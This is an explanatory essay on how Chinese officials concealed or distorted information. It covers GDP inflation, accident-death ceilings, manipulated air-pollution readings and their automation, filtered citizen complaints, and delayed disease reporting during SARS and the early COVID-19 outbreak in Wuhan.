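China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that provinces exaggerate, and it marks their figures down when it calculates national GDP. To do this, it uses the underlying surveys as well as censuses and records of land sales, vehicle registrations and trade. Chen and colleagues asked whether these adjustments are large enough.

The excess in the provincial figures came almost entirely from industry, so they compared reported industrial output with receipts from value-added tax. Local governments must hand over much of this tax to the centre, which makes exaggeration expensive. The economist Wei Xiong, commenting on the paper, expressed the trade-off in a formula. If a province's true GDP is Y, its reported GDP is Y′, it collects tax at rate t and it owes the centre a share c of reported GDP, it keeps

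tY − cY′.

Suppose a province's true output Y is 100, its tax rate t is 20%, and the share c of reported output that it owes is 10%. If it reports honestly, it collects 20, owes 10 and keeps 10. A province that reports 110 still collects 20 but owes 11, so it keeps 9. Its leader gives up a tenth of the local budget to look 10% more successful, which may seem worthwhile to someone who expects to leave soon.

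After about 2008, tax receipts grew more slowly than reported industrial output, while the NBS adjustment stayed at about 5% of GDP. Chen and colleagues replaced official growth in industry, construction and trade with growth in tax receipts, and calculated that nominal GDP grew by 9.65% a year from 2010 to 2016, compared with an official 11.50%. Their main estimate, that official growth was about 1.8 points too high, comes from this comparison.

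Their second method estimated how industrial output had moved with indicators such as electricity use, rail cargo and trade before 2008, and used that relationship to predict later output. The economist David Dollar, who also commented on the paper, pointed out that this method gave a much smaller overstatement.

| Period | Annual overstatement, tax method (points) | Annual overstatement, indicator method (points) |
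|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3.3 | −0.4 (growth understated) |
| 2012–16 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2010–16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Almost all of the disagreement between the methods is about 2010 and 2011. Dollar suspected that the tax method was at fault, because China restored tax exemptions for some exports during the financial crisis, and factories could then produce more without paying more tax. Hsieh, one of the paper's authors, replied that they had used receipts before export rebates. That accounts for rebates but not for exempt goods, which were Dollar's concern. Dollar concluded that the robust finding is that growth was overstated by about 1 percentage point a year, and that the paper emphasised the less defensible figure.

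Even a distortion of 1 point a year is small compared with the grain claims of 1958. Hsieh himself said he did not believe Chinese statistics were very far from the truth. Xiong thinks the centre now has too many other sources of information for a breakdown like the famine to recur. The tax bill also limits how much a province can exaggerate, whereas in 1958 the harm from exaggeration fell on the villagers.

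Exaggeration also varied by province. By both methods, the large coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong had fairly reliable figures, while ten provinces in the north-east and the interior, including Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, had overstated their GDP by at least 5% by 2015. Some commentators think a fast-growing province such as Guangdong may even under-report, to reduce its payments to the central government and save some growth to report in a worse year.

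### A statistics bureau with little power

The National Bureau of Statistics allows for provincial exaggeration in the national total but does not publish its corrections province by province, so the public figures do not show which provinces exaggerated. Chen and colleagues and Xiong both suggest that the bureau wants to avoid confronting or embarrassing provincial leaders, who far outrank its head. Some of these leaders sit in the Politburo.

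The premier announces a national growth target each year, and Xiong suspects that the National Bureau of Statistics is also reluctant to publish a result well below it.

Other parts of the state have tried to check the official GDP figures. At the conference where Chen and his co-authors presented their paper, the economist Eswar Prasad recalled a former senior official who distrusted the NBS figures and built his own measure of GDP. It differed significantly from the official one, and he took it to the State Council, China's cabinet. Two weeks later the NBS sent him a letter saying that no other institution could legally collect GDP data. Prasad's story is second-hand, but it describes an independent estimate that reached the top of the government and met resistance from the agency it could embarrass.

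### Li Keqiang's three indicators

Li Keqiang, who later became premier, was running Liaoning province when he discussed its economy with American diplomats in 2007. A cable published by WikiLeaks records him calling GDP figures "man-made" and therefore unreliable. He preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending, and said with a smile that other figures were "for reference only". He thought the rail figures fairly accurate because the railway charges by weight. Lending figures tend to be accurate because borrowers pay interest on the loans.

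All three indicators can be traced through payments. A factory manager doesn't want to pay for electricity he didn't use, and a bank wants interest on every yuan it lends. Li could therefore learn something about the economy without asking officials whose careers depended on the answer.

The indicators suited Liaoning, a province of heavy industry, but would miss much of the growth in an economy shifting towards services. They also work best while they are obscure, because if the party began to promote officials for electricity consumption, a county might waste electricity to raise its figure. Li's method also depended on his own scepticism and did not correct the official figures that everyone else used.

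### Confessions and new controls

According to Xiong, Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia all officially admitted overreporting both GDP and tax revenue. The admissions typically came after corruption cases had brought down the previous leaders, and they helped the new leaders obtain larger subsidies or transfers from the central government.

Local statisticians could have known about the padding long before this, but admitting it became worthwhile only after a change of leadership. A new leader could blame his predecessor, so M was close to zero, and the prospect of extra money made R positive. As Xiong notes, he also had a reason to overstate his predecessor's padding, so even the admitted amounts need checking. The admission about tax revenue also weakens the tax method, because comparing output with tax receipts would miss part of the padding if some provinces inflated both.

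The central government has tried to reduce local control over the figures. From 2012 the NBS had firms enter their data directly into an online database that it controlled, but local governments still found ways to interfere. Henglan, in Guangdong, reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan for 2012, and NBS auditors found 2.22 billion. Since the 2019 accounts, the NBS, rather than the provinces, has also calculated provincial GDP. This makes it harder for a province to alter its total, but the calculation still depends on firms reporting honestly.

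In September 2024 China's legislature amended the Statistics Law to punish falsification more heavily, which raises C, the penalty for concealment. The campaign of February 2026 to teach officials a "correct" view of performance could instead weaken the motive to conceal. If superiors really attach less importance to headline growth, a poor figure does less harm to an official's career, and he has less reason to hide it. The law can deter only officials who think that someone will check their figures. For the campaign to work, officials must believe that a slow year won't count against them at the next round of promotions.

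## Accident deaths and air pollution when officials are judged on them

Officials who need fast growth have a reason to tolerate dangerous mines and dirty air. In the 2000s the Chinese leadership tried to change this by also judging local officials on accidental deaths and air quality. Local governments at first supplied both sets of figures. They kept control of the death counts, but from 2012 the central government took over the measurement of air pollution, so researchers can compare the two arrangements.

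### The death ceilings

Local leaders could hide even a large accident. In July 2001 a tin mine flooded in Nandan county, in southern China's Guangxi region, and 81 miners died. Survivors and managers knew at once, and the county's leaders learned of the deaths soon afterwards. Official reports went from the county to the prefecture and then to the regional government, so the county's leaders were able to stop the news at the first step. The county's party secretary, Wan Ruizhong, had taken bribes from the mine's owner, and an honest report would have invited an investigation. The deaths stayed secret for about two weeks, until journalists exposed them. The state executed Wan in 2004, but in 2001 he presumably thought he had a good chance of getting away with silence.

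In 2004 the central government gave each province a set of "death ceilings", one for each category of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would harm officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with the ceilings and found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category.

A break is suspicious because luck decides whether a province with a ceiling of 100 deaths has 99 or 101. Across many provinces and years, honest totals should therefore fall just above the ceiling about as often as just below it. But going over the ceiling matters a lot to an official's career. If many provinces report 99 deaths and hardly any report 101, officials are probably doing something to stay within the ceiling.

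Officials could be preventing accidents, since they can watch the count during the year and act when it gets close to the ceiling. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 100 deaths has recorded 96 by the end of November and can expect eight more in December. If deaths occur independently, the chance that it exceeds the ceiling is about 90%. If it shuts its most dangerous mines for the month and cuts the expected number to two, the chance falls to about 5%. The mines might reopen in January, but fewer people would really have died in December.

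Because accidents are partly a matter of luck, a real safety drive should still leave some provinces one or two deaths over the limit. Officials can avoid this by altering the figures, for example by moving a late December accident into January or leaving out a victim who died weeks later in hospital. The sharper the drop in the number of provinces just over the limit, the harder it is to explain by safety alone. Fisman and Wang describe their finding as suggestive of manipulation, and annual totals can't support a much stronger claim.

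The ceilings may have saved lives as well. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang take this to mean that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. City officials are closer to the mines and roads than provincial leaders and can do more to make them safe. They are also closer to the records, and a safety target gives them a new reason to hide deaths from the province. The larger decline could therefore reflect both fewer deaths and more underreporting. Separating the two would require a death count from someone who isn't judged on the result.

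In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised people who design safety incentives to imagine themselves as the inspector. The inspector may respond by making things safer and by manipulating the measure of his performance, and a designer should expect both.

### Blue-sky days

China's air quality target had a threshold too. From 2000, 113 cities had to publish a daily air pollution index, and the government called a day with an index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day". The index was the highest of three scores, for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles 10 micrometres or less across). The PM10 score was usually the highest.

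The number of blue-sky days counted towards a city's annual environmental assessment. Between 2006 and 2010, if p was the share of blue-sky days in the year, a city with automated monitoring equipment scored

20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

points for air quality, with nothing below 30% and the full 20 points above 85%. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. A city with 292 blue-sky days, or 80% of the year, scored 18.2 and needed 19 more days for full marks. There was also a prize at stake. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012), cities needed 80% blue-sky days from 2003, and 85% from 2007, to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city".

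Steven Andrews, an American environmental consultant, noticed that many cities reported suspiciously many days with air pollution just under the limit. In his most striking example, reported in Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, Chengdu had 52 days just under the limit in 2007 and none just over it.

A city can produce a cluster of days just under the cutoff without altering any readings. If it is short of blue-sky days, it can close factories, ban some driving or make firms burn cleaner fuel, and the air gets cleaner for a while. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) looked for a way to tell such measures from falsified data. They reasoned that a city controls only part of its pollution, because the rest depends on factors such as wind. A city might aim slightly below the cutoff, but the weather would push some days well below it and others above it. Honest readings could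 therefore cluster below the cutoff, but their frequency should change smoothly across it. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that someone changed the numbers afterwards. The argument is stronger for air than for accidents, because no city can control a day's average pollution as precisely as a province can track its death count.

Their measure of the drop is

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻,

where f⁺ is how common readings are just above the cutoff and f⁻ is how common they are just below it. If readings just above are half as common as those just below, θ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. With honest data it should be close to zero.

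The test can give the wrong result when applied to the published index. The formula that converts a pollutant's concentration into a score changes slope at certain points. For sulphur dioxide it does so at exactly 100, so with honest reporting about three times as many scores would fall just above 100 as just below it. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by obtaining the confidential daily concentrations that the cities had sent to the central government between 2001 and 2010.

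In the 2013 version of their paper, the test flagged PM10 data from 61 cities, or 55% of the sample. At a 5% significance level, it would be expected to flag five or six by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. The test found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. These pollutants seldom decided whether a day counted as blue-sky, so altering their readings would have been risky and brought little benefit.

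Ghanem and Zhang also paired cities with similar geography and compared their pollution reports on days with similar weather. They took visibility data from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the pollution figures. Suspicious reports were more likely on clear days with little wind. Pollution accumulates when the air is still, but people have little reason to doubt the official label when visibility is good.

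The technicians who calculated the daily averages were probably the first to know the true figures, and they could falsify an average without inventing any readings. A daily PM10 average needed only twelve hours of valid readings, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. The centre compiled the figures it received and had no independent way to verify them.

*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated, or about 208 days over the decade. But both papers test for manipulation around the cutoff. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and no break would appear.

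### Readings sent straight to the centre

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of PM2.5, a finer particle that China did not yet include in its index. Residents could compare these with the official statistics, which typically suggested lower levels. Consulates in four other cities followed. As public doubts grew, the government tightened its air quality standards in 2012 and began building an automated national monitoring network, at an expected cost of over 2 billion yuan.

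Most of the money went to equipment for pollutants that cities had not measured before. For PM10, the instruments and the method stayed the same, but the readings now went to the central government in real time. Before automation, local environmental bureaus collected and submitted the data without outside checks. Cities joined the network in waves, with deadlines at the start of 2013 and 2014 and in November 2014.

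To measure how much pollution cities had been hiding, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the dates on which the cities switched. The air doesn't get dirtier on the day a station starts sending its readings elsewhere, so if recorded pollution jumps that day, the earlier figures were probably too low. Their regression discontinuity design compares readings from shortly before and after the switch, allowing for any gradual trend. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities.

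Recorded PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the average level after automation. Greenstone and colleagues checked other explanations. Satellite measurements of haze and the American consulates' readings showed no jump at the switch, and the weather did not change abruptly. The new system also required more hours of valid data for each daily average, but this alone could not have produced the rise.

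The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched exactly on their deadlines. These cities had probably not timed the switch for a season when pollution was falling, which could have hidden their past under-reporting. In a separate comparison, cities that switched at the start of 2013 continued to report 24–32% more PM10 over the following year, relative to cities that had not yet switched.

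The pollutants whose readings changed most were the ones that mattered for officials' evaluations.

| Pollutant | How often it decided the index | Break at the blue-sky cutoff, 2001–10 | Change in readings at automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM10 | More than 90% of the time | 61 cities | +35% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Almost never | None found | +6% |
| Sulphur dioxide | Seldom | None found | No significant change |

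Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities. It was positive and statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities whose air was actually dirtier, but it had no clear relationship with the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption. Officials apparently hid pollution mainly because their cities had a lot of it, whether or not they were corrupt.

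Ghanem and Zhang, by contrast, had found the strongest signs of manipulation in richer cities. The two results may be compatible. Ghanem and Zhang's test measures how confident one can be that readings near the cutoff are false, while the jump at automation measures how far readings had been lowered at any level of pollution. Officials in a rich city with moderately dirty air could get the results they wanted by slightly lowering a few readings, while those in a poor city with very dirty air might have had to lower most of them.

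The false figures had also misled the public. When automation began, online searches for face masks roughly tripled, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. Publicity about the new system may explain some of the increase. The increase was larger in cities that had under-reported pollution, but they may also have had more news coverage of it.

### Tampering with the stations

Once local officials could no longer edit the readings, some interfered with the air the instruments sampled. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental officials in Chang'an district got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton into the sampling inlet, so that the instrument drew in filtered air. The national monitoring centre noticed abnormal readings, and in 2017 a court convicted seven people. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, people acting for the head of the city's environmental bureau interfered with six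 stations about a hundred times between April 2017 and March 2018, blocking inlets and spraying water around the equipment. The environment ministry noticed the abnormal data, and a court convicted sixteen people, including the head of the bureau.

Tampering of this kind is hard to hide because cotton in one inlet lowers the readings at that station while nearby stations go on recording the same smog. Greenstone and colleagues describe automatic alerts that warn the central government when readings from neighbouring stations don't match. To avoid the alert, a city would have to tamper with all its stations at once and keep the results plausible, which would involve many more people who could reveal it. In the reporting model, automation raised q, the chance that someone discovers a concealment.

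Officials could still clean the air when it mattered most to them. BIV, a Canadian business news outlet, reported on a study of air quality in 189 cities during their annual political meetings between December 2013 and March 2016. The air quality index averaged 4.8% lower than usual during the meetings, which last about five days, and pollution rebounded by 8.2% in the five days afterwards. The readings may well have been accurate, but someone who looked only at those five days would have got a false impression of a city's usual air quality.

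A newer worry is that polluters or local officials will influence whoever does the monitoring. Slides from a 2026 conference, ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, discuss research that traces under-reporting to how monitoring services are procured after a reform. In this account, new collusive relationships form in response to the reform. Moving measurement away from local officials may therefore help only until they find ways to influence the new measurers.

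### Why automation worked for air

Several observers can measure PM10 at once, so the centre could check a city's figures against readings that the city didn't control, such as those from satellites, foreign consulates and neighbouring stations that sample similar air. Accidental deaths are harder to check because they can happen anywhere, and somebody has to find the victim, decide whether the death was an accident and assign it to a category. The people best placed to do this may work for the officials who must keep deaths below a ceiling.

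Stations measured PM10 with the same equipment and method before and after the switch to automation, so a mayor whose figures jumped overnight could not blame a new machine or a new definition. If automation had also changed how PM10 was measured, the centre could not have told how much of the jump was due to past under-reporting.

But the centre also had to want accurate figures, and it had not always wanted them. Growing car use was causing cities to miss the air quality standards, so in 2000 the regulator dropped nitrogen oxides from its list of pollutants and relaxed the limits for nitrogen dioxide and ozone. For the next decade it held the detailed data in which Ghanem and Zhang found the breaks, and they point out that monitoring agencies could use the same methods to detect manipulators. By 2012 the embassy's readings had made the official figures embarrassing, and the leadership had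 made cleaner air one of its own goals. It accepted a system that would make the country's recorded air quality look much worse almost at once.

### Complaints that never reached the province

Misconduct by officials is harder to measure than air pollution. To learn about it, the Chinese government invites citizens to complain through hotlines, petition offices and websites. Citizens have little reason to protect a corrupt official, but their complaints are not a fully independent source of information, because the party's propaganda departments collect them and pass them on. These departments monitor public opinion at each level of government and report it to the level above.

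Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, could see both what such a department knew and what it reported. In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a prefecture in south-central China. They included regular reports of online complaints, some for circulation within the prefecture and others for the province. From January to November 2014 the reports contained 1,412 different complaints, of which the department sent 590 to the province. Pan and Chen read each complaint and recorded whom it accused. They also used officials' biographies to identify six counties where at least two of the prefecture's top leaders had been born or had worked.

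| Complaints in 2014 | Identified | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

The department reported to the province half of the accusations against counties without such ties but fewer than a quarter of those against its own bosses. It passed on a complaint that a police chief in a county without ties had led officers in torture to extract confessions, but not a complaint that around ten city-management officers had beaten citizens in a county with ties.

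Pan and Chen adjusted for measures of whether a complaint was minor, unreliable or something the prefecture could deal with itself, since the department might have left such complaints out for innocent reasons. Accusations against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed on to superiors. The result for counties with ties is weaker, at 11 points, and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Complaints that affected many people were less likely to be passed on than individual grievances, and mildly worded complaints were more likely to be passed on than angry ones. One would expect the opposite if the department were choosing the most important cases for its superiors.

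The department's officials had little to gain from candour, because the prefecture's party secretary, not the provincial propaganda department, decided whether they were promoted. They also risked little by leaving things out. Pan and Chen point out that the department technically met its duty, since its reports arrived regularly and contained real grievances, and that superiors find it harder to punish an omission than a forged statistic.

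Most of the complaints were still online, because citizens had posted them on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Provincial officials could have read them without asking the prefecture, but would have had to search for them. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding the strikes mentioned over three years on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, would take 2,080 hours of work. Provinces lacked the staff or software to do this, so they mostly relied on reports from lower-level officials.

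The emails come from a single prefecture, and provincial leaders may have heard more by telephone or in person. The prefecture was not unusual, though, since the leaders of 45 of the 54 others that Pan and Chen sampled at random had the same kind of career incentives relative to their superiors. By December 2016, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture's officials, including those accused in the complaints. The prefecture's party secretary had joined the province's top leadership that year.

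## Disease reporting from SARS to COVID-19

The complaints that Pan and Chen studied had to pass through officials who worked for the accused. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China's health ministry tried to remove such intermediaries from disease reporting by building a computer network through which any hospital could report a patient directly to Beijing. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began treating patients with an unknown pneumonia, but nobody entered a case of it in the network until 3 January.

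### SARS in 2002 and 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. It appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for the US Congress, China waited more than two months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) and its own people.

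The rules at the time made it easy to stay silent. *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health projects in China and Uganda, explains that a province needed the health ministry's permission to announce an epidemic. The law also did not require local governments to report atypical pneumonia, the diagnosis doctors were giving.

By April 2003 SARS had spread to Beijing, where the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters there had been twelve cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew that one military hospital alone had about 60 patients and that seven had died. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his figures, and Time magazine then published them. On 20 April the leadership dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official case count rose from 37 to 339.

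Jiang had already retired, so his penalty for bringing bad news (M in the reporting model) was lower than that of the doctors still working on the wards. He also went to journalists whom neither the ministry nor the army controlled.

### The direct reporting network

Under the old system, hospitals posted monthly totals to the county health department. The county added them up and sent them to the prefecture, and from there they went to the province and then the central government. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* puts the delay at 30 to 40 days when everything went by post, and until the end of 2003 the figures still had to go through every level.

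The new network opened in 2004, on 1 January according to the rabies study and on 1 April according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. It cost 730 million yuan. A hospital that diagnoses one of the listed diseases enters each patient as a separate record within 24 hours. Disease control centres at every level, including the national Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), can see the record. County, prefecture and provincial officials can therefore no longer hold back the total or round it down.

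If each office passes on a report 80% of the time, the illustrative rate used earlier, a report that must go through the hospital, county, prefecture and province reaches Beijing 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a report that depends only on the hospital.

The designers also planned for unidentified diseases. Doctors could file a patient who did not respond to the usual treatment under "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). Yang Gonghuan, a retired official who helped set up the network, told the New York Times, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that this category was a way to catch an outbreak in its earliest stage.

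The network had worked before. In 2013 hospitals used it to report cases of H7N9 bird flu, which they were ordered to do within two hours of confirmation. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online exercise about a feverish traveller arriving from abroad, and that year the head of China CDC, Gao Fu, said there would never be another SARS incident. In November 2019 China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases.

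The reporting system was weakest at the first step, because a person had to decide to report a patient, whereas an automated air monitor sends its readings to Beijing by itself. Duckett and her co-authors argue that China centralised disease reporting after SARS without changing who had authority over whom in normal times. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) makes a similar point about the disease control centres, which in practice answered to local health commissions and governments, not to China CDC. In Wuhan, the city's health commission directly oversaw a dozen hospitals and the city's disease control centre, and reported to both the city government and the province. Over the years, hospitals had got used to consulting local health officials before reporting anything embarrassing.

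### Wuhan in late December 2019

Clinicians and the laboratories they consulted were the first to know. On 16 December Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, noticed a patient whose fever did not respond to any medicine she tried. PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19* reports that doctors at her hospital took a lung sample on 24 December for Vision Medicals, a private company, which produced a partial genetic sequence of the virus within 48 hours. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that a second company, BGI Genomics, finished sequencing it on 26 December.

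China's official accounts differ on who raised the alarm about COVID-19. The state news agency Xinhua, in its *Timeline of China releasing information on COVID-19* (2020), credits Wuhan's disease control centre with detecting the cases. The State Council Information Office's white paper *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), published two months later, credits a hospital that reported its patients to a district disease control centre on 27 December 2019.

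The fullest account is Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), adapted from a book by Dali Yang. By 27 December several hospitals had filed reports with local disease control centres. On 29 December the hospital that the white paper credits told both the city and provincial health commissions about seven patients. Three were from one family with no known link to the Huanan seafood market, to which local officials had connected many of the other patients. The province therefore knew of the outbreak by 29 December, but neither the white paper nor the chronology records anyone in Beijing learning of it before 30 December.

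On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices that asked for information about such patients and demanded secrecy. Somebody posted the notices online within minutes. The same day Ai sent colleagues a photograph of a laboratory report showing a positive result for SARS. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at her hospital, shared it with former classmates in a private chat group.

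Late that evening Gao Fu learned of the outbreak from social media and sent emergency teams to Wuhan. The white paper records that the National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, acted "upon learning of developments", but does not explain how it learned of them. The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020) quotes Gao's deputy, Feng Zijian, conceding that the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously".

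On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours that the disease was SARS or something like it. China Central Television, the national broadcaster, carried the story the next day. On 3 January the police reprimanded Li for making false statements. The new virus turned out to share 79.5% of its genome with the SARS virus. Li caught the new virus, went into hospital on 12 January and died on 7 February, aged 33.

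Li had warned his friends and had not tried to report to his superiors. But the news got out of Wuhan through the leaked notices and the photograph. By punishing people who passed on such messages, the police made it riskier to use the one route that had worked. Dali Yang told the Associated Press that it was "intimidation of an entire profession".

### Patients who did not count

Once the national teams had arrived, Wuhan officials could no longer hide the outbreak, but they still influenced how large it looked. A leaked report from Wuhan Central Hospital describes a call on 3 January in which an official from a district disease control centre told the doctor who handled infection reports to file cases "only after superiors had notified us". City and provincial health authorities had to confirm each case first. In the illustration above, a report that needs the agreement of the hospital,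 the district, the city and the province has a 41% chance of reaching Beijing, the same as without the network.

Wuhan's health commission also counted patients as part of the outbreak only if they had been to the market or had been in close contact with another patient who had. From 4 January, its command centre moved patients to the city's infectious disease hospital only if they had been exposed to the market. It left patients with similar symptoms but no such exposure in general hospitals.

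These criteria excluded the most important evidence, because a patient with no link to the market was a sign that people were infecting each other. In *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry set up by the WHO, reviewed two later studies of the early confirmed cases. The studies linked only 55% to 66% of the cases to the market, so a count limited to people with market exposure would have missed between a third and almost half of the patients.

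On 3 January 2020, staff at Wuhan's Zhongnan Hospital identified three infected members of a family who had never been to the Huanan seafood market. On 9 January the hospital filed two cases in the national system. The system confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared. Two days later the city announced that investigators had found no new patients since 3 January and no clear evidence of transmission between people.

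According to its internal bulletins, China CDC registered no cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals across the country. The Associated Press's *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), based on the bulletins and other internal documents, leaves open whether local officials failed to report the cases or national officials failed to record them. The two missing cases from Zhongnan Hospital suggest that hospitals were not always at fault.

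It is also unclear who was responsible for the criteria. The New York Times attributes them to the city's health commission. But the white paper shows that the National Health Commission and the province jointly drew up nine documents on the disease on 3 January, the day the city began using the criteria, including a protocol for diagnosis and treatment. National officials were therefore at least involved in writing Wuhan's rules at that time.

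### Whether Wuhan hid the outbreak from Beijing

China's central leadership blamed local officials. On 11 February 2020 it removed the two heads of the provincial health commission, and two days later it removed the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan. The record from late December supports the charge against local officials. Dali Yang told the New York Times that the local health administration had clearly chosen not to use the reporting system and was trying to solve the problem within the province.

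The concealment continued when national experts visited. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who went to Wuhan on 9 January, recalled that his hosts seemed very relaxed. They told him the illness was not much worse than seasonal flu and that hundreds of close contacts had stayed healthy.

Some of those who misled Beijing may themselves have been mistaken. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought that Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to fade as bird flu outbreaks had. According to Good Authority, a joint team from the provincial and city disease control centres concluded on 30 December that there were no clusters of cases, even though several members of one family were ill. National experts were in the city from 31 December. Swaine finds that the central authorities generally followed their own emergency procedures except in the early reporting, when both local experts and the first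 central teams failed to see how serious the outbreak was.

What changed minds in Beijing was a patient abroad. On 13 January Thailand confirmed that a traveller from Wuhan was infected. The Thai authorities had no reason to protect Wuhan's leaders, and their finding did not fit the city's figures. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of Wuhan's 11 million residents fly abroad each day, and that any infected person who travels within a given ten days will be detected at the other end. The chance that a particular infected resident turns up abroad is then

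3,000 × 10 / 11,000,000 ≈ 0.27%.

If Wuhan had only the 41 cases it had announced, the expected number of cases abroad would be about 0.1. A single case abroad suggests that several hundred people were infected, and a second, in Japan two days later, suggests more. Outsiders can make this estimate without Wuhan's cooperation.

This evidence supports the charge of local concealment mainly for late December. By 31 December Beijing knew of the outbreak, but for about two more weeks it had a misleading picture of how the disease spread.

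### What Beijing kept from the public

A government can tell the public less than it knows even when its subordinates inform it badly. The table compares what Chinese health authorities had learned or ordered in January with what they announced, based on the Oxford University Press chronology and the Associated Press documents.

| Date | Inside the health authorities | Announced to the public |
|---|---|---|
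| 5–6 January | A Shanghai laboratory sequences the virus and warns the National Health Commission that it is dangerous; China CDC starts a Level II emergency response | 59 cases, with no clear evidence of transmission between people |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission tells provincial officials, in a confidential teleconference, to prepare for a pandemic | No warning |
| 15 January | Provinces receive 63 pages of instructions to act on within five hours; China CDC moves to its highest alert | The risk of sustained transmission between people is low |
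| 18 January | A second edition of the instructions admits that the outbreak is spreading and that cases without a link to the market are growing | Four new cases in Wuhan |
| 20 January | Experts have reported to senior officials in Beijing | The respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirms on television that people are infecting each other, including 14 medical staff |

The government's white paper gives a different account of those days, in which the National Health Commission "unveiled" the first instructions on 15 January and "released" the second edition on 18 January. According to the chronology, the commission distributed both confidentially, and the second became public only on 22 January. In the white paper, the commission cautioned at the teleconference that it did not yet know how the disease spread. In the blunter leaked memo, Ma Xiaowei, the commission's head, told officials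 that all localities must prepare for and respond to a pandemic, and made social stability a priority in the run-up to the political meetings in March, according to Dawn's version of the story. The Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly guessed that the leaders wanted to let events play out a little longer.

On 18 January, two days before Xi Jinping warned the public, Wuhan hosted a banquet for tens of thousands of people. The Associated Press estimated from later data that more than 3,000 people had been infected by the time of the warning. Zuo-Feng Zhang, an epidemiologist in Los Angeles, told the agency that acting six days earlier might have saved Wuhan's hospitals from collapse. Other experts said that the government might have delayed the warning to prevent hysteria, and that it was acting quickly in private.

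National officials had been restricting information for about two weeks by then. On 1 January a National Health Commission official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any results about the outbreak. Two days later, according to a Caixin report cited in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Timeline of the CCP's Coronavirus Cover-up* (2020), the commission banned institutions from publishing anything about the disease and ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples. The committee's position is clear from the title, but the order to the institute also appears in Yang's chronology.

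Official timelines date China CDC's sequencing of the virus to 7 January, but a paper by the agency's own experts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* indicates 3 January. WHO received the sequence on 11 January. In Global Times' *China's clear anti-epidemic timeline refutes Western media accusations*, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had reported the epidemic to WHO immediately. But Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, recalled that its headquarters learned of the outbreak on 31 December from an American disease-alert website and then asked China to confirm it.

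How much the top leaders knew is harder to establish than what the health commission knew. The white paper says Xi gave instructions on a possible epidemic at a 7 January meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, but the instructions have not been published. It also says Premier Li Keqiang set requirements on 13 January, while the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* dates Li's first instructions to 20 January. The Congressional Research Service found little evidence in the public record that containing the epidemic was a high priority for the top leaders before 20 January.

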